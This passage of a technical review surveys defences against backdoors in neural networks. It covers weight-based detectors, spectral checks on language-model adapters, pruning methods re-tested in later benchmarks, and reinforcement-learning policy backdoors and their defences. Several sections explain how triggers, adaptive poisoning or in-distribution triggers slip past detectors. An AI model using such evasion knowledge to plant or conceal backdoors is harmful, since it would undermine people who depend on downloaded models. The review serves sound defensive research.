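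Selecting 1,000 weights out of millions is not evidence that the backdoor is sparse. Suppose a defender had 25 clean and 25 backdoored networks with 11 million weights each, and the weights contained no information about which networks were backdoored. About 1,000 weights would still have an AUC above 0.82 or below 0.18 by chance. The selected weights also need not contribute to the backdoor's behavior. They only have to differ consistently between the two groups, perhaps as a side effect of training on poisoned data. Therefore, only results on networks outside the collection can show that the detector works, and even those results don't identify which weights to delete.

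Networks trained from random starting values need another step, because two of them may learn the same filter but keep it in different channels. Weight number 5,000 in one then doesn't correspond to weight number 5,000 in the other. Huster and colleagues therefore sort the values in each tensor from smallest to largest, which makes the lists (0.3, −0.1, 0.2) and (−0.1, 0.2, 0.3) identical. Each feature is now a rank, such as the tenth-largest value in the tensor, rather than a particular weight. Sorting discards the weights' positions, so the classifier compares how their values are distributed.

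These are the AUCs on image models. The last four rows come from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate competition whose attacks were designed to evade detection.

| Networks | Started from | AUC without sorting | AUC with sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 10, object detection | Pre-trained network | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| TrojAI round 11, image classification | Pre-trained network | 0.99 | 0.99 |
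| TrojAI round 13, object detection | Pre-trained network | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| MNIST, 5-layer network | Random values | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Random values | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Random values | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GTSRB, vision transformer | Random values | 0.44 | 0.90 |

Sorting made a large difference for three of the four sets of randomly initialized networks. Its effect on pre-trained networks is less clear. The leaderboard figure for round 11 is 0.99 with or without sorting, but in a breakdown of the same round by architecture, sorting lowers the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for ResNet and from 0.98 to 0.81 for a vision transformer. Huster and colleagues don't reconcile the two sets of figures.

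Except in round 13, these results are better than any noise-based detector has achieved over a comparable range of image models. However, the method generally needs about 50 labelled networks of the same architecture, which TrojAI's organisers supply. A defender who had to make them would need data for the task and about 50 training runs, some on deliberately poisoned images. That is more work than finding 500 clean images for Adversarial Neuron Pruning. The method makes more sense for a website that hosts thousands of variants of one popular network and can reuse the same collection.

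Other weight classifiers also rely on example networks. Hossain and Oates (2022), in *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization*, list not needing training data as an advantage of their method. The method needs no images, but its last stage is a machine-learning classifier that has to learn from example networks. *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks* (2022) needs no backdoored examples, but it requires a clean dataset. It trains a set of networks on that dataset, fits a statistical model to their weights, and treats a new network as suspicious if its weights are improbable under that model.

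### When the new network is unlike the collection

In round 13 of TrojAI, the test networks differed from the training networks in their triggers and in other ways. The linear classifier, which had learned its rule from the training networks, had an AUC of 0.52, barely above guessing. Only one entry scored above 0.8. It reached 0.93 using a form of trigger inversion, which searches the suspect network itself.

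A new trigger alone doesn't necessarily cause such a failure. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small networks on Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing, with either a checkerboard or a watermark as the trigger. They fitted the classifier on networks with one trigger and tested it on networks with the other. The AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00 with sorting, and between 0.45 and 0.63 without it. But the task, architectures and training procedure were the same for fitting and testing, and a network uploaded by a stranger could differ in all of these.

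The chapter on weight analysis in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) argues that the extra patterns a backdoor introduces are more likely to stand out when the main task takes up most of a network's capacity. Huster and colleagues found some support for this in a language round, where their method did better on the simpler models for the hardest task. They suggest using networks no larger than the task requires, which would leave less spare capacity to conceal a backdoor. They didn't test this on image models.

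### Singular values

The TrojAI chapter also describes summarising a layer by arranging its weights as a matrix and computing the singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. The largest is the spectral norm that Zheng and colleagues used to score channels. The rest show whether the stretching is concentrated in a few directions or spread over many, and an unusual pattern may point to a backdoor.

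The most detailed recent test of this idea uses language models. Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, examine adapters, small sets of extra weights that people download to adapt a large model to a task. Each adapter changes a weight matrix by ΔW = BA, where B and A are much smaller matrices. They split this change by attention head, a subunit of a language model's layer, and compute the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on for each piece, largest first. One of their measures is the concentration:

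C = σ₁ / Σᵢ σᵢ

A piece with singular values of 8, 1 and 1 has a concentration of 0.8, and one with 4, 3 and 3 has 0.4. Pitzalis and colleagues expect a backdoor to leave a more structured, localised change than ordinary training does. They feed the concentration and other summaries into a logistic regression, so they too need labelled examples, here clean and backdoored adapters.

The detector's AUC was 0.999 on adapters like those in the collection. When one of four attacks was left out of training and used for testing, the average AUC was 0.943. The method in *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), which summarises a single layer, averaged 0.468 on the same test, slightly worse than guessing. No single layer or head dominated the first detector's decisions, and the most useful measures varied with the attack. The signal seems to be spread across the adapter rather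 than confined to a small set of weights that could be removed.

This detector also transferred poorly. In a broader test, its AUC was 0.635 on one unfamiliar attack. On AdaLoRA, a type of adapter that distributes its capacity differently, its AUC was 0.263 when the training set contained no AdaLoRA adapters. This is far enough below 0.5 that the detector usually rated clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. Pitzalis and colleagues did not test image models or an attacker who imitates the singular values of a clean adapter.

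## How the image-classifier results hold up in later tests

Most of the figures so far come from the researchers who proposed each method and tested it on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-type networks. Later tests with other attacks, other networks and other people's code often gave worse results.

### What the usual experiments leave out

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. About 73% of them used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Most papers tested visible triggers on images with wrong labels, and ResNets were the most common networks. About 42% did not consider an attacker who knows about the defence.

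These choices tend to make a defence look better than it is. A patch that conflicts with the rest of the picture gives the network one isolated feature to learn, which is probably easier to remove than a trigger that blends in with the labelled class. Most papers also used settings found by experiment and gave no clear rule for choosing them on an unfamiliar network. Fewer than half reported clean accuracy, although a defence can lower the ASR just by damaging the network's overall performance.

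Abad and colleagues then ran more than a dozen defences themselves, with default settings, on three datasets and four networks, one of them a vision transformer. They poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the training data. They didn't run Adversarial Neuron Pruning, channel Lipschitzness pruning, Quarantine or Fine-Pruning, which was the third most popular baseline in the papers they reviewed. Their experiments therefore provide no direct evidence about pruning.

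Abad and colleagues tested Neural Attention Distillation, one of the defences in Zheng and colleagues' comparison. On CIFAR-100 it left an average attack success rate of 20% to 33%, depending on the poisoning rate. On ImageNet-1K it reduced clean accuracy to 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. Abad and colleagues accept that default settings probably made several defences look worse than they are. Tuning might have helped, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tune against it.

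Results from single runs were also unreliable. Abad and colleagues ran one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, using BadNets at a 0.5% poisoning rate, and the remaining attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences.

### What a defence costs a network that has no backdoor

Papers usually report how much clean accuracy a backdoored network loses after a defence is applied, and attribute the loss to removing the backdoor. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, point out that this figure combines several effects, since the defence might reduce any network's accuracy and the poison might have lowered accuracy before the defence started.

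To separate the two, they train a twin of each backdoored network with the same recipe and random seed but almost no poison, and run the same defence on both. They work in BackdoorBench, which doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so the twin normally gets ten poisoned images out of 50,000. They use it as a control only if its ASR is below 5%. The quantities they compare are:

reported cost = accuracy of the backdoored network − its accuracy after the defence

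tare = accuracy of the twin − its accuracy after the defence

"Tare" is the container weight that a scale subtracts. The next table gives averages over 11 random seeds, in percentage points, for a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10 with BadNets at a 10% poisoning rate.

| Defence | Reported cost | Tare |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-Pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
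| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 6.50 | 2.49 |

Fine-Pruning slightly improves the backdoored network's reported accuracy but lowers that of its unpoisoned twin by a full point. The backdoored network started at 91.64% and the twin at 93.71%, so the poison had already lowered accuracy by about two points, and the fine-tuning step probably recovered some of that loss. After Fine-Pruning, the twin was still 0.8 points ahead.

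Adversarial Neuron Pruning lowered the backdoored network's accuracy about four points more than the twin's. Xu and colleagues do not attribute this difference to removing the backdoor, because the two networks started with different accuracies.

The reported 6.50 points is also far above the average of 1.47 that Wu and Wang found in their own experiments. It also depends on information that no real defender has, because BackdoorBench sets this method's pruning threshold using the ASR on test images. When Xu and colleagues used a rule that doesn't use the ASR, the tare rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

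Accuracy loss also depends on how much clean data the defender has. On networks with no backdoor, Fine-Pruning lowered accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it. Accuracy losses are therefore not directly comparable between papers that give the defender different amounts of data.

Xu and colleagues also found a fault in BackdoorBench's training settings. Training normally takes smaller steps towards the end, which lets the network settle. For WaNet, the input-aware attack and a third attack called BPP, the benchmark schedules the first reduction in step size too late to take effect. The networks stay undertrained, so almost any extra training improves them. Under these settings, the WaNet twin gained 1.68 points from Fine-Pruning, but it lost 0.86 points once the schedule was corrected. The BadNets twin lost 1.05 points under its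 original schedule and gained 1.95 under the faulty one.

Xu and colleagues read 48 defence papers in full and found that two based their claim of no accuracy loss on networks with this fault.

### Other attacks

Fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and Neural Attention Distillation each reduced the ASR to 5% or less in all 11 of Xu and colleagues' BadNets runs. Against four other attacks, which used blended patterns, reflections and changes to an image's frequencies, the three defences did so in 1 of 69 runs.

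Adversarial Neuron Pruning did better, succeeding in at least half of its runs against each of the four. It lowered accuracy by 6.3 to 7.0 points in those cases, again with the threshold chosen by attack success rate.

Even the BadNets result depends on the set-up. Xu and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 outside BackdoorBench, with 5% of the data poisoned. Fine-tuning it with the same settings succeeded in 1 of 8 runs.

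*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) reports similar results for Fine-Pruning. It also tests a version of Adversarial Neuron Pruning that uses the poisoned training data instead of a trusted clean set, presumably after the paper's own method picked out images that look clean. The table shows the remaining ASR, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Attack | Fine-Pruning, 5% clean data | Adversarial Neuron Pruning, poisoned data |
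|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.1% (92.3%) | 0.0% (85.0%) |
| WaNet | 5.4% (93.2%) | 0.1% (82.2%) |
| Input-aware | 36.8% (92.9%) | 0.0% (83.7%) |
| Blended | 41.4% (91.9%) | 42.5% (88.4%) |
| BPP | 66.9% (93.2%) | 0.8% (88.1%) |
| CTRL, a clean-label attack | 98.5% (92.5%) | 2.3% (93.2%) |

Fine-Pruning nearly always preserves the classifier's accuracy but often fails to remove the backdoor. The results in the second column are encouraging for a defender without trusted data, although most of the accuracies are several points lower. The blended attack survived in both columns.

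A defence's result at a low poisoning rate is hard to interpret without the ASR from before the defence, because the backdoor may have been weak or missing from the start. When Xu and colleagues poisoned 0.5% or 1% of the data with BadNets, the ASR didn't reach 90% in any of five attempts at each rate. However, their blended attack passed 90% at 1% in all five attempts, and Zheng and colleagues' BadNets network had an ASR of 100% at that rate. Whether 1% is enough to create a strong backdoor therefore depends on the trigger and the training recipe.

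### Channel Lipschitzness pruning and other kinds of network

Lin and colleagues reported that channel Lipschitzness pruning failed in 14 of 16 tests, and *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) also found that it failed. That paper considers a user who downloads an encoder, a network that turns images into features, and trains a classifier on top of it. The poison may be in the encoder, the user's own data, or both. The researchers pruned whichever part suited the attack, which a real defender couldn't do, and tried a range of values for the threshold u. Across these kinds of attack, no value gave both a low ASR and high accuracy.

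This is a serious problem for the method. No value of u seems to have lowered the attack success rate enough without also lowering accuracy too much, so a better rule for choosing u wouldn't help.

The original score divides by a variance that batch normalisation stores during training. Vision transformers usually use layer normalisation instead, which recalculates the variance for every input, so there is no stored variance to divide by. The same is true of networks without any normalisation. The score can still use the weights in these cases, but it loses any benefit the variance provided.

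Settings don't transfer easily either. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) used a perturbation limit of 0.012 when it applied Adversarial Neuron Pruning to the adapter of a vision-language model, compared with the 0.4 that Wu and Wang used on CIFAR-10.

Fine-Pruning has done badly on object detectors, which have to locate things in a picture as well as name them. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried pruning thresholds from 10% to 90% on several detectors, including the transformer-based DINO. On DINO, the ASR fell below 50% only at thresholds above 60%, where the detector was also failing on clean images. For attacks that make an object disappear, more pruning raised the ASR, as one would expect, since a detector that is breaking down misses objects with or without a trigger.

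*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) tested pruning on text, using film-review sentences and counting how often a trigger flipped the predicted sentiment. When the trigger was a writing style, pruning had little advantage over fine-tuning. The best pruning method left 28.11% of the labels flipped, and fine-tuning with a higher learning rate left 28.22%. Pruning did more against a trigger based on sentence structure, where one version left 31.71% flipped, compared with 41.73% for standard fine-tuning. Some of these flips may be ordinary mistakes on oddly written sentences rather than effects of the backdoor.

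Xu and colleagues do not include Quarantine in their list of defences, and Abad and colleagues do not test it, so neither work adds to Chen and colleagues' evidence for it.

### When the backdoor shares neurons with normal work

In the table above, Fine-Pruning fails almost completely against a clean-label attack, and a very similar failure occurs in spiking networks. A neuron in a spiking network adds up its input over time and sends a pulse when the total crosses a threshold. These networks suit event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames.

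In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) trained spiking networks with a clean-label backdoor whose trigger lies in the timing of the events. They then ran the pruning stage of Fine-Pruning, without the fine-tuning, on the last spiking layer before the classifier. They ranked its neurons on 2,000 clean samples and stopped pruning once clean accuracy fell by four percentage points.

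These are the falls in ASR, in percentage points, with the standard error over three seeds:

| Dataset | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST, handwritten digits | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 |
| DVS-Gesture, hand gestures | 25 ± 14 | 0 ± 0 |
| CIFAR10-DVS, objects | 12 ± 11 | 28 ± 27 |

Pruning had no effect in half of the cases. The largest fall was 28 points, but its standard error is almost as large, so it may come from a single seed.

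Riaño and colleagues attribute the failure of pruning to shared neurons. Because the poisoned samples keep their correct labels, in their view the network learns the trigger with the same neurons it uses for normal samples, leaving no dormant neurons for pruning to find. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the failure and didn't measure it. A direct test would be to record which neurons change their firing when the trigger appears, then delete those neurons. Examining earlier layers as well as the last would also help, since a backdoor that depends mainly on earlier layers could also survive this pruning.

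If the explanation is right, activation-ranked pruning works only if the backdoor depends on at least some neurons that are barely active on clean inputs. When every neuron the backdoor needs is also highly active on clean inputs, those neurons come late in the pruning order, and the accuracy limit stops the pruning before it reaches them.

Liu and colleagues deliberately produced the same condition with their pruning-aware attack, and fine-tuning helped in that case. Riaño and colleagues expect that fine-tuning would only restore clean accuracy in theirs. The earlier results give reason to doubt this, and running the fine-tuning stage would settle it.

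Pruning works against some clean-label backdoors. Adversarial Neuron Pruning nearly eliminated CTRL, and channel Lipschitzness pruning did the same to another clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. Neither method ranks channels by their activity on clean inputs, so both can remove channels that are highly active on those inputs.

The spiking-network test therefore doesn't show that data-free methods fail when neurons are shared. In channel Lipschitzness pruning, sharing would be a problem mainly because deleting each channel would also reduce accuracy. Quarantine isn't designed to preserve accuracy, so it could still work with shared weights as long as the backdoor lasted longer than normal classification.

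Pruning a network only to save computation can activate a backdoor that was inactive in the full network, as Guo, Brau and colleagues (2026) show in *Silent Until Sparse*.

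## Backdoors in reinforcement-learning policies and the defences against them

A reinforcement-learning agent acts, the environment returns a reward and moves to a new state, and training makes the actions that led to a high return more likely. No label gives the correct action for each observation, so an attacker poisons the rewards instead. The lack of labels also makes defence harder, because the defender often can't tell whether a single action was a mistake.

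The agent's actions also determine what it sees next. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, write a triggered step as:

what the agent sees: s†ₜ = sₜ + f(s₀, …, sₜ)

what happens next: sₜ₊₁ is drawn from P(· | sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the true state, f is the trigger, which can depend on everything so far, and aₜ is the action the policy chooses after seeing s†ₜ. The trigger changes only what the agent sees, so all the damage comes through the agent's actions. The damage can continue after the trigger has gone.

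In their toy example, an agent goes left or right. Going left gives no reward now and a reward of 1 on every later step, for a discounted return of γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Going right gives a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards. If γ is 0.99, the return is 99 for left and 1 for right. A trigger that appears for a single step and sends the agent right therefore lowers its return by 98, even though the reward on that step is higher than usual. An attack success rate would include this as one triggered action but would not measure the size of the loss, so most papers report the return with and without the trigger.

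A trigger can also be another agent's actions. In *PolicyCleanse*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) study two-player games in which a simulated humanoid falls over after its opponent makes a particular sequence of moves. The sequence is 25 steps long by default, and each step consists of 17 numbers, so a defender has to find 425 numbers without knowing the sequence's length in advance.

### TrojDRL: 20,000 frames out of 80 million

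In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) put backdoors into agents that played six Atari games. The trigger was a small patch in the upper left corner of the screen. They considered two attackers. The strong attacker trains the agent for the customer and can alter its observations, actions and rewards. The weak attacker supplies a tampered environment in which the customer trains the agent, and can alter only observations and rewards.

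The trigger makes the agent take one chosen action in the targeted version of the attack and act at random in the untargeted version. The targeted attack worked with 20,000 poisoned frames out of 80 million, or 0.025%, while the untargeted attack needed more poisoned frames. The targeted attack's poisoned share is one-fortieth of the 1% in the CIFAR-10 example, but it used 40 times as many poisoned inputs.

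For Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play, Kiourti and colleagues counted the steps until the agent lost a life:

| Agent | Trigger present | No trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attacker, targeted | 24 | 660 |
| Weak attacker, targeted | 26 | 621 |
| Untargeted | 20 | 741 |
| Normally trained | 723 | 613 |

Twenty to 26 steps is roughly the time between two hits of the ball, so the backdoored agents typically missed the next ball after the trigger appeared. The standard deviations without the trigger were between 364 and 549 steps, so little can be concluded from the differences in the last column. The weak attacker did about as much damage as the strong one, so a customer who keeps the training in-house but uses someone else's simulator is still at risk.

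They also considered three defences designed for classifiers. The spectral-signature method deletes training samples with unusual activations and retrains the network. It needs the training data, which a customer of the strong attacker doesn't have. Retraining is a problem even for a customer who has the data, because going back to the environment may bring in new poisoned states, and the recorded states have no correct labels.

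Activation clustering looks for a group of training samples that produce the same output as the rest but for a different reason. It failed on the targeted agent because the poisoned frames were too few to form a cluster, and because the agent seemed to have two reasons for choosing the target action even on clean frames. When poisoned frames made up 10% of the data, they still fell inside one of the clean clusters. A different setting did separate them, but the researchers could see this only because they knew which frames they had poisoned.

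Neural Cleanse did better on the targeted Breakout agent, where it recovered a pattern that a defender could have recognised by eye as a trigger. It failed on the untargeted agent, as Kiourti and colleagues expected, because it searches for a small change that always leads to the same output. They conclude that existing defences are ineffective for agents, which is too strong for the targeted agent.

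Later attacks are harder to notice. TrojDRL gives the agent a fixed bonus or penalty on poisoned steps, but *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proves that no fixed amount works in every environment. In one counterexample, the agent earns more in the long run by ignoring the trigger than by collecting the bonus, so it doesn't learn the backdoor. In another, the bonuses make a slow route earn more reward than a fast one, so the agent's clean return falls.

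Their own attack, which requires control of the training process, adapts the reward changes to the agent's expected future return. In theory, the policy that does best in the poisoned training is also the best one for the original task whenever the trigger is absent, so a defender could not find the backdoor by measuring clean return. They report higher attack success than earlier methods in six environments, including driving and stock trading, while poisoning less than 0.05% of the data.

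### Projecting observations onto a safe subspace

Bharti and colleagues assume a defender who has downloaded a policy and lacks the resources to retrain it, but can run it for a while in a trigger-free environment. Their defence leaves the policy unchanged and filters the observations it receives.

The defence relies on clean observations varying in only some of the possible directions. Suppose an observation consists of three numbers and the third is always 0 in clean play. If the trigger sets it to 255, the agent sees (12, 40, 255) instead of (12, 40, 0). A filter that discards everything in the third direction restores the clean observation, and the defender doesn't need to know what the trigger was.

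In general, the directions are combinations of many pixels, and the defender finds them as follows:

1. Run the policy for n clean episodes and take one observation from each.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of the observations, Σₙ = (1/n) Σⱼ sⱼsⱼᵀ, and its eigenvectors u₁, u₂ and so on. These are the directions in which the observations vary, and each eigenvalue λᵢ measures how much they vary in that direction.
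3. Keep the d directions with the largest eigenvalues. They span the safe subspace, and the matrix P = u₁u₁ᵀ + … + u_d u_dᵀ projects any observation onto it.
4. From then on, give the policy Ps instead of s.

The defence comes with a guarantee, which rests mainly on the assumption that the trigger lies entirely in the discarded directions. In that case Pf = 0, so P(s + f) = Ps + Pf = Ps, and the policy responds exactly as it would without the trigger. The guarantee also assumes that the policy has a Lipschitz constant L, so that small changes in an observation cause limited changes in behaviour, and that the average size of the triggered observations is at most B. With probability at least 1 − δ, the return lost compared with the best policy is then at most

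L/(1 − γ)² × √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε

provided that

n ≥ C d B² L² K⁴ ‖Σ‖² / (g² (1 − γ)⁴ ε²) × (D + log(2/δ))

Here D is the number of values in an observation, g is the gap between the last eigenvalue kept and the first one discarded, K describes how spread out the observations are, and C is a constant. The loss has two parts. The first, ε, comes from estimating the subspace from a sample, and more clean episodes reduce it. The second comes from discarding directions that clean observations use a little, and more data cannot remove it.

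The paper's abstract shortens the bound to O(D/((1 − γ)⁴ε²)), which leaves out the factor d. With d included, the number of samples grows with the square of D if the safe subspace takes up a fixed share of all the directions. The bound also grows steeply as γ approaches 1, since (1 − γ)⁻⁴ is 100 million when γ is 0.99. The formula shows what makes the problem hard, but it would be a poor guide to how many episodes to collect.

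Bharti and colleagues tested the defence on two Atari games. In Boxing, the agent's input was 32 numbers from the game's memory, and the trigger set an unused number to 255. The backdoored agent then walked up to its opponent and let itself be beaten. The defence kept 24 directions, and the agent recovered its clean return within the 24 samples they plotted.

In Breakout, each observation was four screens of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and the trigger was a 6-by-6 square in the corner that made the paddle stop. The agent again recovered, but the plotted sample sizes run into the tens of thousands. One reason is that n observations span at most n directions, so a defender who wants to keep d directions needs at least d observations. The best d for Breakout was about 20,000, or 71% of all directions, so the safe subspace is hardly low-dimensional. Taking one observation from each game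 would require at least 20,000 games, although using about twice as many observations from fewer games also worked.

Choosing d is easier than choosing the threshold in channel Lipschitzness pruning. If d is too small, the agent loses information it needs, and if d is too large, the trigger gets through. In both games, the right value came just before the first sharp drop in the eigenvalues. A defender can find this drop from clean data alone.

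The defence did worse in a later comparison by Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *BIRD*. They used an untargeted attack and averaged the returns over five backdoored policies per game:

| Game | Clean, no defence | Clean, projection | Triggered, no defence | Triggered, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 | 142 | 8 | 140 |
| Space Invaders | 610 | 238 | 19 | 325 |
| Qbert | 13,488 | 4,941 | 150 | 6,180 |
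| Seaquest | 1,719 | 932 | 146 | 853 |

With the projection on, the trigger made little consistent difference, so the filter removed it. But the filter itself reduced the agents' clean return by between 46% and 63%. Chen, Guo and colleagues suspect that it distorts clean observations, which is the part of the loss that more data can't remove. They were comparing the filter with their own method, and a better choice of d might have helped.

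The projection is also slow for images. The work at every step grows with D², which is about 800 million for Breakout.

*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies the same approach to programs that control mobile-phone networks, again assuming that the trigger stays outside the safe subspace. It uses 2,048 clean states by default, but recovery stayed at 100% with only eight, which suggests that the observations in this setting vary in very few directions.

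### Triggers that look like ordinary play

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, defeated the projection with a different trigger. In Breakout, where the ball knocks tiles out of a wall, they used a missing tile that the game's mechanics would not produce in practice. They call this an in-distribution trigger because it looks like it could belong to the game.

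The projection didn't remove the missing-tile trigger. The agent's return stayed low regardless of the number of clean samples, and changing d made little difference. Tiles often disappear in clean play, so the directions that describe missing tiles have large eigenvalues and belong to the safe subspace.

The three-number example shows why adjusting d doesn't help. Suppose the first two numbers both vary in clean play but are never high at the same time. An attacker can use (200, 200, 0) as the trigger, and the filter will pass it unchanged, because a subspace contains every combination of its directions, including those that never occur in clean play. To exclude this trigger, the defender would have to discard a direction that the agent needs.

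This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the trigger breaks its main assumption. But the attacker chooses the trigger, so a defender has no good reason to rely on that assumption. Vyas and colleagues also found that the defence took several days to run, longer than it took to train the agent.

### Watching the policy's activations

A trigger that looks normal on the screen may still have an unusual effect inside the network. To test this, Vyas and colleagues used a grid world in which an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The trigger was a cross made of lava squares, and when it appeared, the backdoored agent walked into the lava. Without the trigger, both this agent and one with no backdoor succeeded in about 95% of episodes.

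They compared the 256 neurons of the policy network in 1,000 episodes where the goal was visible and 1,000 where the trigger was. Some neurons responded quite differently, and the differences were statistically significant. They then built a detector from clean episodes only:

1. Record the activations of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes.
2. For each neuron, find the range between, say, the 2nd and 98th percentiles.
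3. In a new episode, count the activations that fall outside these ranges, and raise an alarm if there are too many.

The best version detected 92% of the triggered episodes and falsely flagged 3% of the clean ones. The results section gives the highest AUC as 0.98, but the introduction gives it as 0.96.

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried nine sets of percentiles with 80 alarm thresholds each and picked the best using triggered episodes. A defender could use clean episodes to set the false-alarm rate, but not to measure how many triggers a setting would catch. At a 3% false-alarm rate, the detector would raise about 30 false alarms a day for an agent that runs 1,000 clean episodes daily. The detector also classifies whole episodes, so its alarm could come too late for a car that must hand control back to its driver before a crash.

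It is also unclear how much of the signal comes from the backdoor. A cross of lava is rare, so the neurons of an agent without a backdoor might also respond unusually to it. Vyas and colleagues trained such an agent but don't report running the detector on it.

### Searching for whatever makes the agent lose

Other defences search for the trigger through its effect on the agent's return. Guo, Li and colleagues train an opponent whose reward is the negative of the suspect agent's. The opponent acts for 10 or 40 steps, depending on the game, then stands still for 50 more while the defender checks whether the agent's return collapses. They repeat this with many random starting conditions. On 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each game and body type, the method classified every agent correctly. A single run found a trigger in as few as 11.6% of cases for four-legged agents, so it may take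 dozens of runs to be confident that an agent is clean. A full run takes about six hours. The method doesn't need the agent's weights for detection, but it covers only triggers made of an opponent's moves. The researchers chose the number of steps partly by looking at other backdoored agents, and they acknowledge that the method is sensitive to an attacker who adapts to it.

*BIRD* uses the agent's value network, which estimates future return and is often trained alongside the policy. Training on poisoned rewards makes this network's estimates high when the trigger is present. Chen, Guo and colleagues therefore search for a small, compact change to the observations that raises the estimate, then apply it in a clean environment and measure the actual return. If the return falls by at least 90% of the largest possible difference, they report a backdoor. To remove it, they reset the 10 to 30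 neurons that respond most strongly to the recovered trigger and retrain the agent with that trigger present. In Qbert, this raised the return with the trigger present from 150 to 12,694, while the clean return stayed at about 13,400. Retraining in a clean environment raised the triggered return only to 173, which fits the earlier explanation that clean inputs leave dormant backdoor neurons unchanged.

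*SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses techniques for explaining a policy's decisions to identify the trigger, then retrains the agent to ignore it. Its main theoretical result is that the retraining improves the agent's return in a poisoned environment and bounds the change in its return in a clean one. The paper reports significantly better results than earlier defences in tests against three common attacks.

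*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trained opponent with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that tries many sequences of moves in a simulator and concentrates on the promising ones, which here are those that make the suspect agent lose. When the agent is in use and its opponent's moves match a known trigger, the method plans a few steps ahead and substitutes a safer action. It needs neither the agent's weights nor any retraining, and it handles triggers that are patches as well as those that are sequences of moves. For humanoid agents, detection succeeded more than 99% of the time, and replanning raised the win rate from 35% to 53%.

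The search in both two-player methods evaluates an entire sequence of moves. In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) criticise earlier defences for working only on whole models or trajectories, needing the agent's internal parameters, or covering only certain attacks. They aim to defend a running agent at each step, as the car in the earlier example would need.

### What the defender still has to trust

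The next table shows what the six defences described in most detail above require. The clean-data entry for *SHINE* follows the comparison by Chen, Chin and colleagues.

| Defence | Access to the agent | Clean data or simulator | Trusted rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-subspace projection | Its actions | Clean episodes | No |
| Activation detector | Its activations | Clean episodes | No |
| *PolicyCleanse* | Its actions, and its weights for the repair | Simulator in which the defender controls the opponent | Yes |
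| *BIRD* | Its weights and value network | Clean environment | Yes |
| *SHINE* | Its weights | No clean data | For retraining |
| *Plan2Cleanse* | Its actions | Simulator, which can be approximate | Yes |

Each of the six defences needs clean episodes, a clean simulator or trusted rewards. *Plan2Cleanse* lists its method as needing no clean data in its comparison, and allows for an environment that may be poisoned. But the method recognises a trigger by the reward the agent loses, so it still needs trusted rewards.

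Searching for triggers that lower an agent's reward can fail in a realistic case. The weak attacker in *TrojDRL* supplies the environment, which rewards the agent for taking the target action when the trigger is present. A defender who tests the finished agent in the same environment would therefore miss the attacker's trigger. The same problem affects *PolicyCleanse* and the detection step of *BIRD*. The defender can avoid it by writing an independent reward function, which is easy when the reward is a game score and harder when it is something like good driving.

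*BIRD* also relies on the attacker's training having left a trace in the value network. Chen, Chin and colleagues describe a 2025 attack, InfrectroRL, that adds a backdoor to a trained policy by editing its weights directly. Such an attack need not change the value network, and a supplier might not provide that network.

The two defences that use no rewards both depend on clean recordings, but the projection is much more sensitive to contamination than the activation detector. In the Boxing experiment, the projection kept every direction with an eigenvalue of at least 10⁻¹⁰. If just one of 24 recorded observations had contained the trigger, the value of 255 would have given the trigger's direction an eigenvalue in the thousands, and the trigger would have become part of the safe subspace. The activation detector uses percentiles, which a few triggered episodes among 10,000 would barely change,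 so it might work on recordings that are only mostly clean, such as logs from normal operation. However, Vyas and colleagues trained it only on clean recordings.

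## Whether weight and sparsity signals persist in policy networks

Most of the agent defences described so far run the policy and monitor its behaviour. Weight detectors can sometimes identify a backdoored image classifier without running it, and they might also work on policies. The TrojAI programme has tested this on hundreds of policies. The evidence on sparsity is mostly indirect and comes from experiments that pruned clean policies.

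### The agents in the TrojAI rounds

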